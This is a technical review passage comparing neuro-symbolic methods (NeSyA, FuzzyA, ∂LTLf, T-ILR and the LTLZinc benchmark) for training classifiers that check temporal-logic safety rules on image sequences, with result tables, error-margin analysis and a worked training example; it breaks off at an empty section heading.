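Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo had already trained a perception module through an automaton in 2023, in *Grounding LTLf Specifications in Image Sequences*. Their method, which Manginas and colleagues call FuzzyA, uses the product semantics from the previous section instead of probabilities. For each transition into a state, FuzzyA multiplies the value of the previous state by the value of the transition's condition. It then combines the results with the product "or", a + b − a × b, to get the state's new value.

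In the driving example, the product formulas give the same values as NeSyA after step 1. At step 2, two routes lead into "caution", with values 0.14 × 0.97 = 0.136 and 0.86 × 0.679 = 0.584. NeSyA adds them to get 0.720, which is correct because the automaton cannot have been in "free" and "caution" at once. The product "or" gives 0.640 because it subtracts an overlap, as if both routes could happen together. The values of the three states then add up to 0.92 instead of 1, and the error carries into later steps.

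Manginas and colleagues tested both methods on artificial driving sequences. Each image showed three to five yes-or-no symbols as pairs of emojis with added noise. The three rules had automata with 3, 4 and 6 states. For each rule, the team generated 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant sequences for training and the same number for testing. The classifiers learned only from the verdicts. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, averaged over five runs, and the training time in minutes.

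| Rule | Length | NeSyA: accuracy | FuzzyA: accuracy | NeSyA: minutes | FuzzyA: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.8 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 21.4 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.7 | 31.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.1 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.7 | 43.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 2.3 | 55.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 29.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 57.7 |
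| 3 | 30 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 86.6 |

FuzzyA did no better than chance on the third rule at length 30. Length alone does not explain its failures, since it did better on the first rule at length 30 than at 10 or 20. Its results on the first rule also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.22 at length 20.

Manginas and colleagues also tested DeepStochLog, a grammar-based system that computes the same probabilities as NeSyA and therefore reaches the same accuracy. For the most complex rule at length 30, one update on 16 sequences took DeepStochLog about 30 seconds and NeSyA 0.08 seconds. NeSyA's later test on surveillance video is harder because it uses a small number of real recordings.

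### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

In the worst case, the size of an automaton grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of size n. The classifier also has to process the steps one after another, so it makes poor use of graphics processors, which are designed to do many calculations at once.

*T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the formula directly, without an automaton. It starts at the last step and works backwards, using the fact that "φ until ψ" holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and "φ until ψ" holds at the next step. It computes "and" as a minimum and "or" as a maximum, which are their Gödel forms. A refinement layer then looks for the smallest change to the network's outputs and the predicted verdict that makes them fully consistent with the rule. Training compares the refined verdict with the label.

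In *Time to Reason*, largely the same team drops the refinement layer and uses the formula's value as the verdict. This method, ∂LTLf, works with any of the three fuzzy semantics. One of its examples has the form □(*p* → ◇*q*), like the rule for the two devices that whenever A is in state 4, B is in state 7 then or later. In that example, the perception module gives *p* the values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2 over three steps, and *q* the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7.

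Under Gödel semantics, ◇*q* is the largest value of *q* from the current step on, which is 0.7 at all three steps. The implication *p* → ◇*q* is the larger of 1 − *p* and ◇*q*, so it has the values 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. "Always" takes the smallest of these, and the result is 0.7. The other methods give different results for the same readings:

| Method | Value of the rule | Readings that affect training |
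|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.7 | only *q* at step 3 |
| Product | 0.781 | all six |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | none |
| Exact probability, from the automaton | 0.814 | all except *p* and *q* readings that cannot change the verdict |

In this example, every reading can change the verdict, so the exact calculation also trains on all six. The product value is lower than the exact probability because *q* at step 3 appears in the condition for every step, and the formula treats these appearances as independent.

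The last column matters more for learning. If the recording was in fact a violation, the Łukasiewicz version would rate it as fully compliant and provide no gradient to correct the error. Missing gradients are common under Łukasiewicz semantics. *Time to Reason* cites a result that "always" over n steps provides a gradient for only 1 in n! of the possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten steps.

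### Which equivalences survive

In ordinary LTLf, an engineer can write the same rule in several equivalent ways, but only some of these equivalences hold under fuzzy semantics. Listing them requires three more operators. "φ weak until ψ" (W) is like "until" but also holds if φ stays true to the end without ψ happening. "φ releases ψ" (R) means that ψ must hold up to and including the step where φ first holds, or to the end if φ never does. "Strong release" (M) is like "releases" but also requires φ to happen.

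| Equivalence | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| ◇φ = true U φ | yes | yes | yes |
| □φ = ¬◇¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
| weak next φ = ○φ ∨ ¬○true | yes | yes | yes |
| φ R ψ = ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ) | yes | yes | yes |
| φ M ψ = ¬(¬φ W ¬ψ) | yes | yes | yes |
| φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ | yes | no | no |
| φ M ψ = ψ U (φ ∧ ψ) | yes | no | no |
| φ R ψ = ψ W (φ ∧ ψ) | yes | no | no |

The last three depend on the distributive law, which makes "a and (b or c)" equal to "(a and b) or (a and c)". Minimum and maximum obey it, but the product and Łukasiewicz operators do not, which is why the two versions of the driving rule in the previous section had different values.

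An engineer can write a factory rule such as "do not package until inspection is complete" with "weak until", or as "until" joined by "or" to "never package". If "not packaging" has the values 0.5 and 0.4 over two steps and "inspection complete" has 0.6 and 0.7, the "weak until" version gives 0.764 under product semantics and the "or" version gives 0.792. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, they give 1 and 0.8. When every symbol is exactly 0 or 1, all versions agree with ordinary LTLf, so the choice of wording matters mainly in training, when the symbol values are still uncertain.

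Gödel semantics keeps all the equivalences but gives the worst learning results. *Time to Reason* compared the three semantics on rules involving two to eight image classes, again with labels only for the verdicts. The table gives percentages averaged over handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

| Semantics | Images right, 2 classes | 4 classes | 6 classes | 8 classes | Verdicts right, 8 classes |
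|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 99.9 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 89.2 | 96.0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 94.9 | 64.0 | 49.2 | 37.6 | 87.7 |
| Gödel | 99.9 | 62.2 | 32.1 | 19.9 | 86.2 |

With eight classes, the Gödel version of ∂LTLf recognised only one image in five but still got 86 percent of the verdicts right. Neural networks without the rule got between 82 and 91 percent of the verdicts right, so 86 percent is probably not much better than always giving the more common answer. T-ILR, which also uses Gödel semantics, had exactly the same accuracies as this version in every test, which suggests that its refinement layer contributed nothing to learning here.

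### Fuzzy or probabilistic?

When Andreoni and colleagues introduced T-ILR, they compared it only with FuzzyA. On 20 rules, with one symbol per step and sequences of up to four digits, T-ILR recognised 87.9 percent of the images and FuzzyA 84.1 percent. The gap was larger on longer sequences. With two symbols per step and lengths of up to 20, T-ILR reached 99.8 percent and FuzzyA 69.6 percent. The tests in *Time to Reason* point to a different conclusion from these results, which seemed to favour dropping the automaton.

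Those tests used three parallel streams of images. Each dataset had 1,000 sequences, 800 of them for training, and each result is an average over ten runs. The tests mainly compared ∂LTLf with product semantics, NeSyA, and a revised version of FuzzyA from the *LTLZinc* benchmark. On sequences of 2 to 10 steps, the three usually differed by less than one percentage point. The largest gap was on one set of rules with six digit classes, where ∂LTLf recognised 95.7 percent of the images, FuzzyA 95.6 and NeSyA 91.3.

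*Time to Reason* then fixed the rule and varied the length from 20 to 200 steps. With four classes, length made no practical difference to any of the three. With eight classes it did:

| Length | Verdicts right: ∂LTLf | NeSyA | FuzzyA | Images right: ∂LTLf | NeSyA | FuzzyA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| 100 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
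| 140 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| 180 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 88.3 |
| 200 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 86.3 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 92.2 |

Both automaton methods got worse on long sequences, while ∂LTLf stayed roughly level. NeSyA's decline was small. The gap of 1.8 points at length 200 amounts to between three and four verdicts per run, since the test sets had 200 sequences. FuzzyA declined much more. Without the rule, a recurrent network got 56 percent of the verdicts right at length 200, and a transformer got 53 percent. For long sequences and a few hundred training examples, having the temporal rule mattered far more than how the classifier computed it.

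The earlier paper found probabilities far better than fuzzy values, and the later one found them equal or slightly worse. Much of the disagreement comes from using different versions of FuzzyA. Manginas and colleagues used the original code with minimal changes. The revised version rescales the state values after each step so that they add up to 1, and trains on the sum of the accepting states' values. The original loss instead combines those values with a fuzzy "exclusive or" for compliant sequences, and a different formula for violations.

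*Time to Reason* tested both versions. With four classes and 200 steps, the original recognised 22.8 percent of the images and the revised version 97.8 percent, the same as NeSyA. Changing the loss accounted for most of the improvement. FuzzyA's loss, more than fuzzy logic itself, therefore probably explains both the large gap that Manginas and colleagues measured and T-ILR's early success against FuzzyA.

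The tasks also differed. In the driving test, several symbols could be true in one image, and there were only 200 training sequences. In the later tests, each image belonged to exactly one class, there were four times as many training sequences, and the learning rate was ten times lower. Any of these differences could change the ranking. *Time to Reason* does not establish why NeSyA falls behind on the hardest tasks. NeSyA calculates the probability exactly, so the cause is more likely to be how it trains the perception module than how it applies the rule.

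The running times also conflict. FuzzyA took about 23 times as long as NeSyA in the hardest driving test, but NeSyA was slower in the later tests. Differences in code may have contributed to this reversal, since the revised FuzzyA processes sequences in batches and *Time to Reason* used its own version of NeSyA. The advantage of ∂LTLf is too large to attribute to such differences. For sequences of length 200 with eight classes, its logic took 1.6 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 24 for FuzzyA and 33 for NeSyA. These figures exclude the time needed to build the automata.

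For a safety monitor, NeSyA still has two advantages. Its output is a probability if the perception module's probabilities are sound, whereas the 0.781 in the example above only approximates one. NeSyA can also run live, because it needs only the current state probabilities and the next frame. ∂LTLf works backwards from the end of the recording, so a live monitor using it would have to re-evaluate the formula as new frames arrive. All three methods train the same kind of perception module, so a developer could in principle train one with ∂LTLf, then use it with NeSyA's automaton.

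### Quantities, deadlines and changing situations

LTLf works with true-or-false symbols and numbered steps. Many safety rules concern measured quantities and deadlines, such as "whenever the pressure exceeds 8 bar, the flow through the valve must reach 2 litres per second within 5 seconds". *Signal temporal logic* can express this directly. Its basic conditions compare a measurement with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals, as *Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks* (2024) sets out. The example becomes

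□(pressure > 8 → ◇[0,5] flow ≥ 2).

Signal temporal logic also has a *robustness* score, which measures by how much a signal satisfies or violates a rule. For example, if pressure must always stay below 8 bar and the readings are 6.5, 7.7 and 7.2, the score is 0.3, the smallest margin. If one reading is 8.4, the score is −0.4. Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues note that this gives neural networks a continuous training signal. An operator can also read the score as a safety margin, which a probability of compliance does not provide. But the standard score uses minimum and maximum, like Gödel semantics, so it usually depends on a single reading. It also depends on when the sensor takes its readings, because a pressure spike between two samples leaves the score unchanged. *GradSTL* (2025), which brings signal temporal logic into neuro-symbolic learning, stresses that the samples have to represent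 the underlying process well.

STLnet, cited in *Safe Model-based Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), enforces rules written in this logic on recurrent networks that handle several variables at once. Ferfoglia, in *Interpretable Time Series Classification via Temporal Logic Embeddings*, uses the formulas as concepts instead of requirements. Ferfoglia's classifier, STELLE, measures how a signal relates to a collection of formulas and learns which of them matter for each class. This can explain a classification in readable terms, but it does not guarantee that the classifier follows a rule an engineer has written.

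*Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) adds time to the fuzzy method that handles rules about all objects of a kind. In its football example, a variable stands for all the players a detector has found in the scene, so one formula can cover any number of them.

*Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) describes models in which the situation at each step also depends on the situation before it. NeSyA reads each frame separately, and only its automaton carries information from one frame to the next. A Markov model could give less weight to one odd reading because a device seldom leaves state 4 after a single step. The transitions can follow written rules, chance or a neural network, so a developer can write down the known rules of a game and let a network learn how the opponent moves. The situation can include continuous quantities such as positions,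 and the model can generate sequences that obey the rules as well as classify them.

This flexibility makes exact results impractical, because there are usually too many possible situations to track. De Smet and colleagues instead use a *particle filter*, which follows a random sample of them. From each sampled situation, the method calculates exact probabilities for the parts of the next one that have finitely many possible values, and samples the continuous quantities. The results are estimates whose accuracy depends on the sample size, whereas NeSyA can sum over every state because its automata are small.

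## Do both kinds of rules together beat a neural network alone?

Few researchers have tested classifiers that use relational constraints and a temporal rule together, although many safety rules need both. Two studies from 2025 tested the combination on six artificial tasks. In a conference paper, Lorello and colleagues found that classifiers with both kinds of written rules usually did best. In a longer paper later that year, Lorello, Manginas and colleagues trained all the classifiers more intensively and found no overall winner. On sequences of the same length as before, the classifier with both kinds of rules beat a purely neural one by a wide margin on two tasks, lost by a wide margin on one, and lost by less on the other three.

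### How LTLZinc builds a test

Both studies used LTLZinc, a program that generates labelled sequences from a rule. The user supplies labelled images, relational constraints, and an LTLf formula that refers to those constraints. The constraints are written in MiniZinc, a language for describing problems whose solutions must satisfy a list of conditions.

LTLZinc converts the formula into an automaton. For each transition, it finds and stores the combinations of symbols that meet the condition. To create a sequence, it takes a random walk through the automaton, picks a stored combination for each step, and replaces each symbol with a random image of the right class. The sequence complies with the rule if the walk ends in an accepting state. If the user asked for a violation but the walk ends in an accepting state, the program backtracks and tries another path. Because LTLZinc has the whole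 path, it can label every stage.

The six tasks use handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and small pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The clothing classes are numbered alphabetically, from bag (0) to trouser (9), so the constraints can compare and add them. In the formulas, ↔ means "if and only if".

| Task | Images per step | Constraints | Temporal rule | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
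| 1 | 5 clothing | *p*: Y < Z; *q*: V, W and X are the same | □(*p* ↔ ○○*q*) | 8 |
| 2 | 5 clothing | as in task 1 | □((*p* ∧ ○*p* ∧ ○○*p*) → ○○○*q*) | 5 |
| 3 | 3 digits | *p*: X, Y and Z all differ; *q*: X < Y + Z | ◇*p* ∧ (*q* U ○*p*) | 5 |
| 4 | 1 digit, 2 clothing | as in task 3 | as in task 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 digits | *p*: W + X = Y + Z | □(*p* ↔ weak next ¬*p*) | 4 |
| 6 | 3 digits | *p*: X + Y = Z; *q*: X + Y = 2Z | □(*p* ↔ ○*q*) | 4 |

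In task 5, the equation has to hold at every other step, but the last step is again a special case. "Weak next" is always true there, so the equation must hold there too, and an alternating sequence that ends on a violation breaks the rule. For task 6, the longer paper gives a different formula, □(*p* ↔ weak next ¬*q*), so the two papers' results on that task may not be comparable.

### Task 3 in full

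At each step of task 3, the classifier sees three digits, X, Y and Z. Constraint *p* holds if they all differ, and *q* holds if X is less than Y + Z. A sequence complies if *p* holds at some step *k* after the first, and *q* holds at every step from 1 to *k* − 2. The ◇*p* in the formula is redundant, because the other half already requires *p* to occur.

The automaton leaves its starting state after the first step. It is then in "waiting" as long as *q* holds and no later step has satisfied *p*. If *q* fails, it moves to "last chance", and *p* must hold at the next step. Once it reaches "accepted" or "rejected", later steps cannot change the verdict.

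| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted:** X, Y, Z | 2, 5, 5 | 9, 4, 4 | 6, 8, 1 | 7, 1, 3 |
| All different (*p*) | no | no | yes | yes |
| X < Y + Z (*q*) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Automaton after the step | waiting | last chance | accepted | accepted |
| **Rejected:** X, Y, Z | 2, 5, 5 | 9, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 1 | 7, 1, 3 |
| All different (*p*) | no | no | no | yes |
| X < Y + Z (*q*) | yes | no | yes | no |
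| Automaton after the step | waiting | last chance | rejected | rejected |

The sequences differ in a single image, the middle digit at step 3, which is an 8 in the first and a 6 in the second. If a perception module confuses the two digits, the classifier will get a verdict wrong even if the rest of it applies the rule perfectly.

Three random digits all differ 72 percent of the time, so with purely random images, the second step would decide most sequences and the remaining images would be irrelevant. LTLZinc avoids this by steering its walks away from the final states, strictly at first and then a little less each time a final state comes within reach. This makes the sequences more demanding but less like real sensor data.

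### How the studies compared the classifiers

LTLZinc generated 400 sequences for each task. The researchers used 320 for training, 40 to choose the best version of each classifier, and 40 for the final test. The sequences have 10 to 20 steps, and the longer paper added a second set with 50 to 100 steps.

All classifiers used the same type of small image-recognition network as their perception module. The constraint module was either a Scallop program containing the constraints or a small neural network, and the temporal module was either the automaton or another small network. This section calls the four combinations "no rules", "temporal rule only", "constraints only" and "both".

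Lorello and colleagues set Scallop to keep only the most probable proof (k = 1), which they had found the best compromise between speed and accuracy in early trials. They ran the automaton with NeSyA's probabilistic calculation and with a fuzzy version based on FuzzyA. They also tried FuzzyA's special loss, which had caused much of FuzzyA's trouble when classifiers learned from verdicts alone. Here the loss made no significant difference, probably because these classifiers had labels at every stage and depended less on the verdict.

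The conference paper covers 96 variants, each trained on six tasks from three random starting points, for 1,728 training runs. For each of the four combinations, it reports the variant with the best average accuracy over four stages: symbols, constraints, automaton states and verdicts. The verdict makes up a quarter of that average, so another variant may have given more accurate verdicts. The longer paper uses the same selection method, after discarding the runs in which training diverged.

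The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the test sequences, and the standard deviation over the three runs if it exceeds 10 points. The results for the longer paper are those with Scallop, to match the conference paper.

| Source and length | Task | No rules | Temporal rule only | Constraints only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper, 10–20 steps | 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 91 |
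| | 2 | 50 | 67 | 50 | 67 |
| | 3 | 50 | 49 | 50 | 63 ± 28 |
| | 4 | 50 | 48 ± 12 | 50 | 67 |
| | 5 | 50 | 50 | 80 ± 26 | 71 |
| | 6 | 48 | 52 | 62 ± 11 | 76 |
| Longer paper, 10–20 steps | 1 | 91 | 50 | 92 | 50 |
| | 2 | 88 | 74 | 88 | 71 |
| | 3 | 45 | 69 | 45 | 95 |
| | 4 | 47 | 62 | 52 | 90 |
| | 5 | 80 | 50 | 98 | 60 ± 17 |
| | 6 | 73 | 50 | 83 | 52 |
| Longer paper, 50–100 steps | 1 | 88 ± 16 | 50 | 96 | 50 |
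| | 2 | 77 | 58 | 80 | 57 |
| | 3 | 49 | 76 | 51 | 96 |
| | 4 | 51 | 54 | 50 | 78 |
| | 5 | 75 ± 35 | 50 | 93 ± 11 | 54 |
| | 6 | 93 | 50 | 98 | 52 |

In the conference paper, the classifier with both kinds of rules has the highest or joint highest verdict accuracy on every task except task 5. Lorello and colleagues conclude that, apart from that task, this combination "dominates over other groups". The purely neural classifier does no better than guessing on tasks 2 to 6. Task 1 does not distinguish between the classifiers, because 90 percent of its test sequences have the same verdict and a program that always gave that verdict would score 90 percent. On task 3, one run with both kinds of rules reached 91 percent, but training instability lowered the average to 63 percent.

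The longer paper gives a different ranking. Using both kinds of rules together still gives the best results on tasks 3 and 4, by a much wider margin than before. On the other four tasks, written constraints followed by a neural temporal module give the best results at both sequence lengths. On the short version of task 2, the Scallop variant ties with the purely neural classifier, and the best result, 96 percent, comes from a variant that uses ProbLog to compute the constraints' probabilities exactly.

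On short sequences, "constraints only" gets an average of 76 percent of the verdicts right across the six tasks, compared with 71 percent for "no rules", 70 percent for "both" and 59 percent for "temporal rule only". Scallop with a neural temporal module, which Lorello and colleagues suggest as a "reasonable compromise across multiple tasks", is no better than guessing on tasks 3 and 4, so it would be a poor choice for safety rules like the ones in those tasks.

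ProbLog gave results similar to Scallop's except on task 6. There its classifiers recognised 99 percent of the digits but got only 53 percent of the constraints right on short sequences, and their verdicts were no better than chance. A correct program that receives almost perfect digits should get almost every constraint right. The most likely explanation is a fault in the program, its numerical handling or the scaling of its probabilities, so this result is weak evidence about exact reasoning. Lorello and colleagues report only that few runs converged on tasks 5 and 6.

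### Did the neural network get enough training?

Purely neural classifiers performed much better in the appendix to the conference paper than in the main comparison. In the main comparison, the researchers trained the perception module for 5 epochs (passes through the training data) and then the whole classifier for 20. For the appendix, they trained the whole classifier for 50 epochs, raised the learning rate tenfold and gave the image labels more weight.

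With this training, the neural classifier got 89 percent of the verdicts right on task 2, 88 on task 5 and 77 on task 6. The classifiers with both kinds of rules had scored 67, 71 and 76 on the same tasks. The neural classifier stayed at 50 percent on tasks 3 and 4, and on task 1 it matched the 90 percent achieved by always guessing the most common verdict. Its average over the six tasks rose from 56 percent in the main comparison to 74, slightly above the 72.5 percent average of the classifiers with both kinds of rules.

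The training curves suggest that the first figures were so low because training ended too early. On task 5, the neural classifier made almost no progress for 20 epochs and then improved sharply between epochs 20 and 40. On task 2, it improved sharply between epochs 10 and 20. In the main comparison, training ended after 20 epochs at a tenth of the learning rate, probably before either improvement could happen. Lorello and colleagues also suspected that training was incomplete, because the best version of a classifier almost always came from near the end of training.

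The appendix alone doesn't show that the neural classifier is better, because the classifiers with rules never received the longer training. The longer paper's test is fairer because it used the higher learning rate for all combinations and trained each for both 20 and 50 epochs. With both kinds of rules, accuracy rose from 63 to 95 percent on task 3 and from 67 to 90 on task 4. It barely changed on task 2 (67 to 71) and fell on task 5 (71 to 60) and task 6 (76 to 52), although the change of formula may have affected task 6.

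On task 1, the fall from 91 to 50 percent does not mean that the classifier got worse. In the longer paper, three of the six combinations scored exactly 50 percent on this task in every run that converged, which suggests that the test set was balanced and that these classifiers always gave the same answer. If so, the purely neural classifier's 91 percent in the longer paper is a real success, unlike its 90 percent in the conference paper.

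Most of the advantage in the conference paper therefore came from comparing rules with an undertrained network. Undertraining does not explain the advantage on tasks 3 and 4, because longer training did not help the neural classifier there.

### How much could be chance?

With 40 test sequences, each verdict is worth 2.5 percentage points. For a classifier with true accuracy *p*, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) on *n* sequences is

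√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 40 ) = 0.079 at 50 percent accuracy.

About 95 percent of results lie within two standard errors, so a classifier that guesses will usually score between 35 and 65 percent. Averaging three runs doesn't remove this error, because all three use the same 40 sequences. A standard deviation of zero doesn't show that the accuracy is precise either, because in the longer paper it often means that only one run converged.

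For the difference between two classifiers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/40 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/40 ).

The margin is 22 points if both results are near 50 percent and 13 if both are near 90. The formula treats the two results as independent, but the classifiers are tested on the same sequences and probably fail on some of the same ones, which would make the true margin smaller. Calculating it would require each classifier's output for each sequence.

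In the conference paper, the classifier with both kinds of rules leads the purely neural one by 13 to 28 points on tasks 2 to 6, with margins of error of 20 to 22 points. Only the 28-point lead on task 6 is clearly larger than its margin of error, and it disappears when the network gets the longer training. With that training, the network leads by 22 points on task 2, where the margin of error is 18.

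The next table applies the formula to the short sequences in the longer paper. A plus sign means the classifier with rules did better than the one without.

| Task | Both minus no rules | Margin | Constraints only minus no rules | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −41 | 18 | +1 | 12 |
| 2 | −17 | 17 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | +50 | 17 | 0 | 22 |
| 4 | +43 | 18 | +5 | 22 |
| 5 | −20 | 20 | +18 | 13 |
| 6 | −21 | 21 | +10 | 18 |

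With both kinds of rules, the gains on tasks 3 and 4 and the loss on task 1 are far too large to be due to chance. The losses on tasks 2, 5 and 6 are borderline. Written constraints alone bring a clear gain only on task 5.

The long sequences are a separate test, so they help settle the doubtful cases. On them, the two kinds of rules together again scored lower than the neural network alone on task 2 (by 20 points), task 5 (by 21) and task 6 (by 41). Chance is unlikely to explain the same result on both tests, though the neural network's results on task 5 varied greatly between runs.

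Neither paper reports missed breaches and false alarms separately. The distinction matters most for the classifiers with exactly 50 percent accuracy. A classifier that always answers "compliant" would miss every breach, and one that always answers "violation" would raise an alarm on every recording, but both would be 50 percent accurate on a balanced test set.

### Which rule helps on which task?

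LTLZinc labels every stage, so the longer paper can also show where the classifiers go wrong. The table gives the percentage of constraints and automaton states that each classifier got right on short sequences, again using Scallop.

| Task | Constraints: no rules | Constraints only | Both | States: no rules | Constraints only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 90 | 92 | 69 | 70 | 56 |
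| 2 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 81 | 85 | 63 |
| 3 | 91 | 98 | 97 | 54 | 59 | 95 |
| 4 | 87 | 89 | 84 | 55 | 55 | 90 |
| 5 | 71 | 97 | 64 | 77 | 98 | 41 |
| 6 | 91 | 96 | 96 | 82 | 88 | 50 |

The written constraints help most on task 5. The neural constraint module is only 71 percent accurate at determining whether W + X equals Y + Z, whereas the Scallop program gets this right whenever the digits are recognised correctly. The task's temporal rule is a simple alternation, which a neural temporal module can learn.

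On tasks 3 and 4, the difficulty is learning the temporal rule. The neural temporal module gets little more than half of the states right, even on task 3 when Scallop supplies constraints that are 98 percent correct. This is surprising because five states and two yes-or-no constraints allow only 20 situations, and the training data contain about 4,800 labelled steps. Neither paper explains the failure. A better training method might succeed, which would shrink the automaton's advantage. But a developer who already has the rule can use the automaton, provided the rest of the classifier trains well with it.

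The automaton alone is not enough on tasks 3 and 4 either. It reaches 69 percent on task 3 and 62 percent on task 4 when a neural module supplies the constraints, compared with 95 and 90 percent when Scallop supplies them. The two kinds of rules clearly complement each other only on these two tasks.

On the other four tasks, replacing the neural temporal module with the automaton makes the verdicts worse, although the automaton contains the correct rule. This may be because all four rules begin with "always", so one misread step can send the automaton into a rejecting state that it never leaves. If this happens in nearly every sequence, the classifier rejects nearly everything and scores about 50 percent on a balanced test set, as several of these classifiers did. A neural temporal module trains on the imperfect output of the earlier stages and can learn to ignore some of the errors.

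On task 5 in the appendix to the conference paper, the purely neural classifier got 88 percent of the verdicts right, though it got only 72 percent of the constraints right. This tolerance for constraint errors is good for accuracy, but an engineer could not use the constraint readings to explain the verdicts.

The automaton can also affect the modules before it. In the conference paper, Scallop's constraint accuracy on task 4 was 86 percent with a neural temporal module and 79 percent with the automaton. The Scallop program was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how each temporal module affects the perception module's training, or from the scaling of its probabilities.

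### Longer sequences

Lorello and colleagues report that on sequences of 50 to 100 steps, verdict accuracy was either close to guessing or close to perfect. Combinations that already worked on short sequences generally improved, and the others did not. The paper's figures support this only in part. They cover 36 results for each length, from six combinations (including those with ProbLog) on six tasks.

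| Verdict accuracy | Short sequences | Long sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent or less | 16 | 20 |
| 61 to 89 percent | 11 | 8 |
| 90 percent or more | 9 | 8 |

The number of results in the middle falls only from 11 to 8, so the split is just a tendency. On task 2, no combination exceeded 80 percent on long sequences, and on task 4 the best result was 84 percent, from ProbLog and the automaton.

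The longer sequences, with about five times as many labelled steps, hardly improved the recognition of symbols or constraints. Lorello and colleagues write that the purely neural classifiers did not benefit either. These classifiers' verdicts on task 6 are an exception, improving from 73 to 93 percent.

On long sequences, the classifiers that used ProbLog with a neural temporal module got every test verdict right on tasks 1 and 5. This doesn't establish that they are reliable enough for a safety monitor, because a classifier with a true error rate of 7 percent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 40 out of 40 right.

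### How much help did the neural network have?

The purely neural classifier contained no written rules, but LTLZinc used the rules to produce some of the classifier's training labels, namely the truth of each constraint and the state of the automaton at every step. On task 1, each step has five symbol labels, two constraint labels and one state label. For 320 sequences of about 15 steps, that makes roughly 38,000 labels in addition to the 320 verdicts. To label real recordings the same way, a developer would have to label the symbols by hand and then apply the rules to them.

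Lorello and colleagues conclude that no task can be learned effectively from verdict labels alone. However, the purely neural experiments they describe used labels at every stage, so those experiments do not test this conclusion. *Time to Reason* did train purely neural classifiers on verdicts alone, on different tasks that also involved temporal rules. As the number of image classes grew, the classifiers' accuracy at identifying symbols fell towards random guessing. This is expected because a network cannot learn what each symbol means from verdicts unless a rule connects the two. The LTLZinc comparisons therefore probably understate the value of rules for real recordings, which often have no labels except the verdict.

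## Why does training stall or diverge when the modules are joined?

Some of the poor results with both kinds of rules come from failed training runs. When Lorello and colleagues first trained all the modules together from random starting values, training diverged on all but very simple tasks: the optimizer never settled on a solution. They blame the perception module's very low initial confidence, often called a *cold start* problem. The untrained module misclassifies the images, and a written constraint program turns those errors into confident predictions that the constraints are violated.

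### One training step from a cold start

In task 5 of LTLZinc, each step shows four digits, and the equation W + X = Y + Z must hold at every other step, including the last. In a compliant recording of three steps, the equation therefore holds at steps 1 and 3. Suppose the untrained perception module gives every digit a probability of 0.1 for every image.

Of the 10,000 combinations of four digits, 670 satisfy the equation, so exact reasoning gives it a probability of 0.067 at every step, whatever the images show. If Scallop keeps only the most probable proof, it counts one combination and returns 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The only compliant pattern is "holds, fails, holds", so the exact probability of compliance is 0.067 × 0.933 × 0.067 = 0.0042.

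The last row of the table shows how strongly the verdict's loss pushes up the network's score for a digit, before the software multiplies this value by the learning rate.

| | Exact reasoning | Most probable proof only |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the equation holds | 0.067 | 0.0001 |
| Probability that the recording complies | 0.0042 | 0.00000001 |
| Loss if the label is "compliant" | 5.5 | 18.4 |
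| Loss if the label is "violation" | 0.004 | almost 0 |
| Strongest push on an image at step 1 | 0.012, towards 4 and 5 | 0.9, towards one digit |

With exact reasoning, the gradient favours 4 and 5 because middle digits occur in more solutions than 0 or 9 do. This gradient is the same for every image, so the network can't learn from it what a 4 looks like. With a single proof, the gradient is 75 times stronger and favours whichever combination the random starting values make slightly more probable. That combination has a 1 in 670 chance of being right. Recordings that break the rule hardly help, because the classifier already rejects them with near certainty.

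Labels on the images can counteract this, but in the main LTLZinc experiments they had only a tenth of the weight of the other labels. At that weight, an image's own label pushes its correct digit up by 0.09. This is more than the misleading push from exact reasoning but only a tenth of the one from a single proof. (The calculation ignores differences in how the software averages the losses.)

Suppose a short period of training on labelled images has raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9. If the digits at step 1 are 3, 5, 2 and 6, both methods give the equation a probability of about 0.66 and the recording a probability of about 0.43. The most probable combination is now the correct one, so training favours the correct digits. The rule can also correct a misreading of the fourth digit, because 3 + 5 = 2 + Z holds only when Z is 6.

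### What pre-training costs

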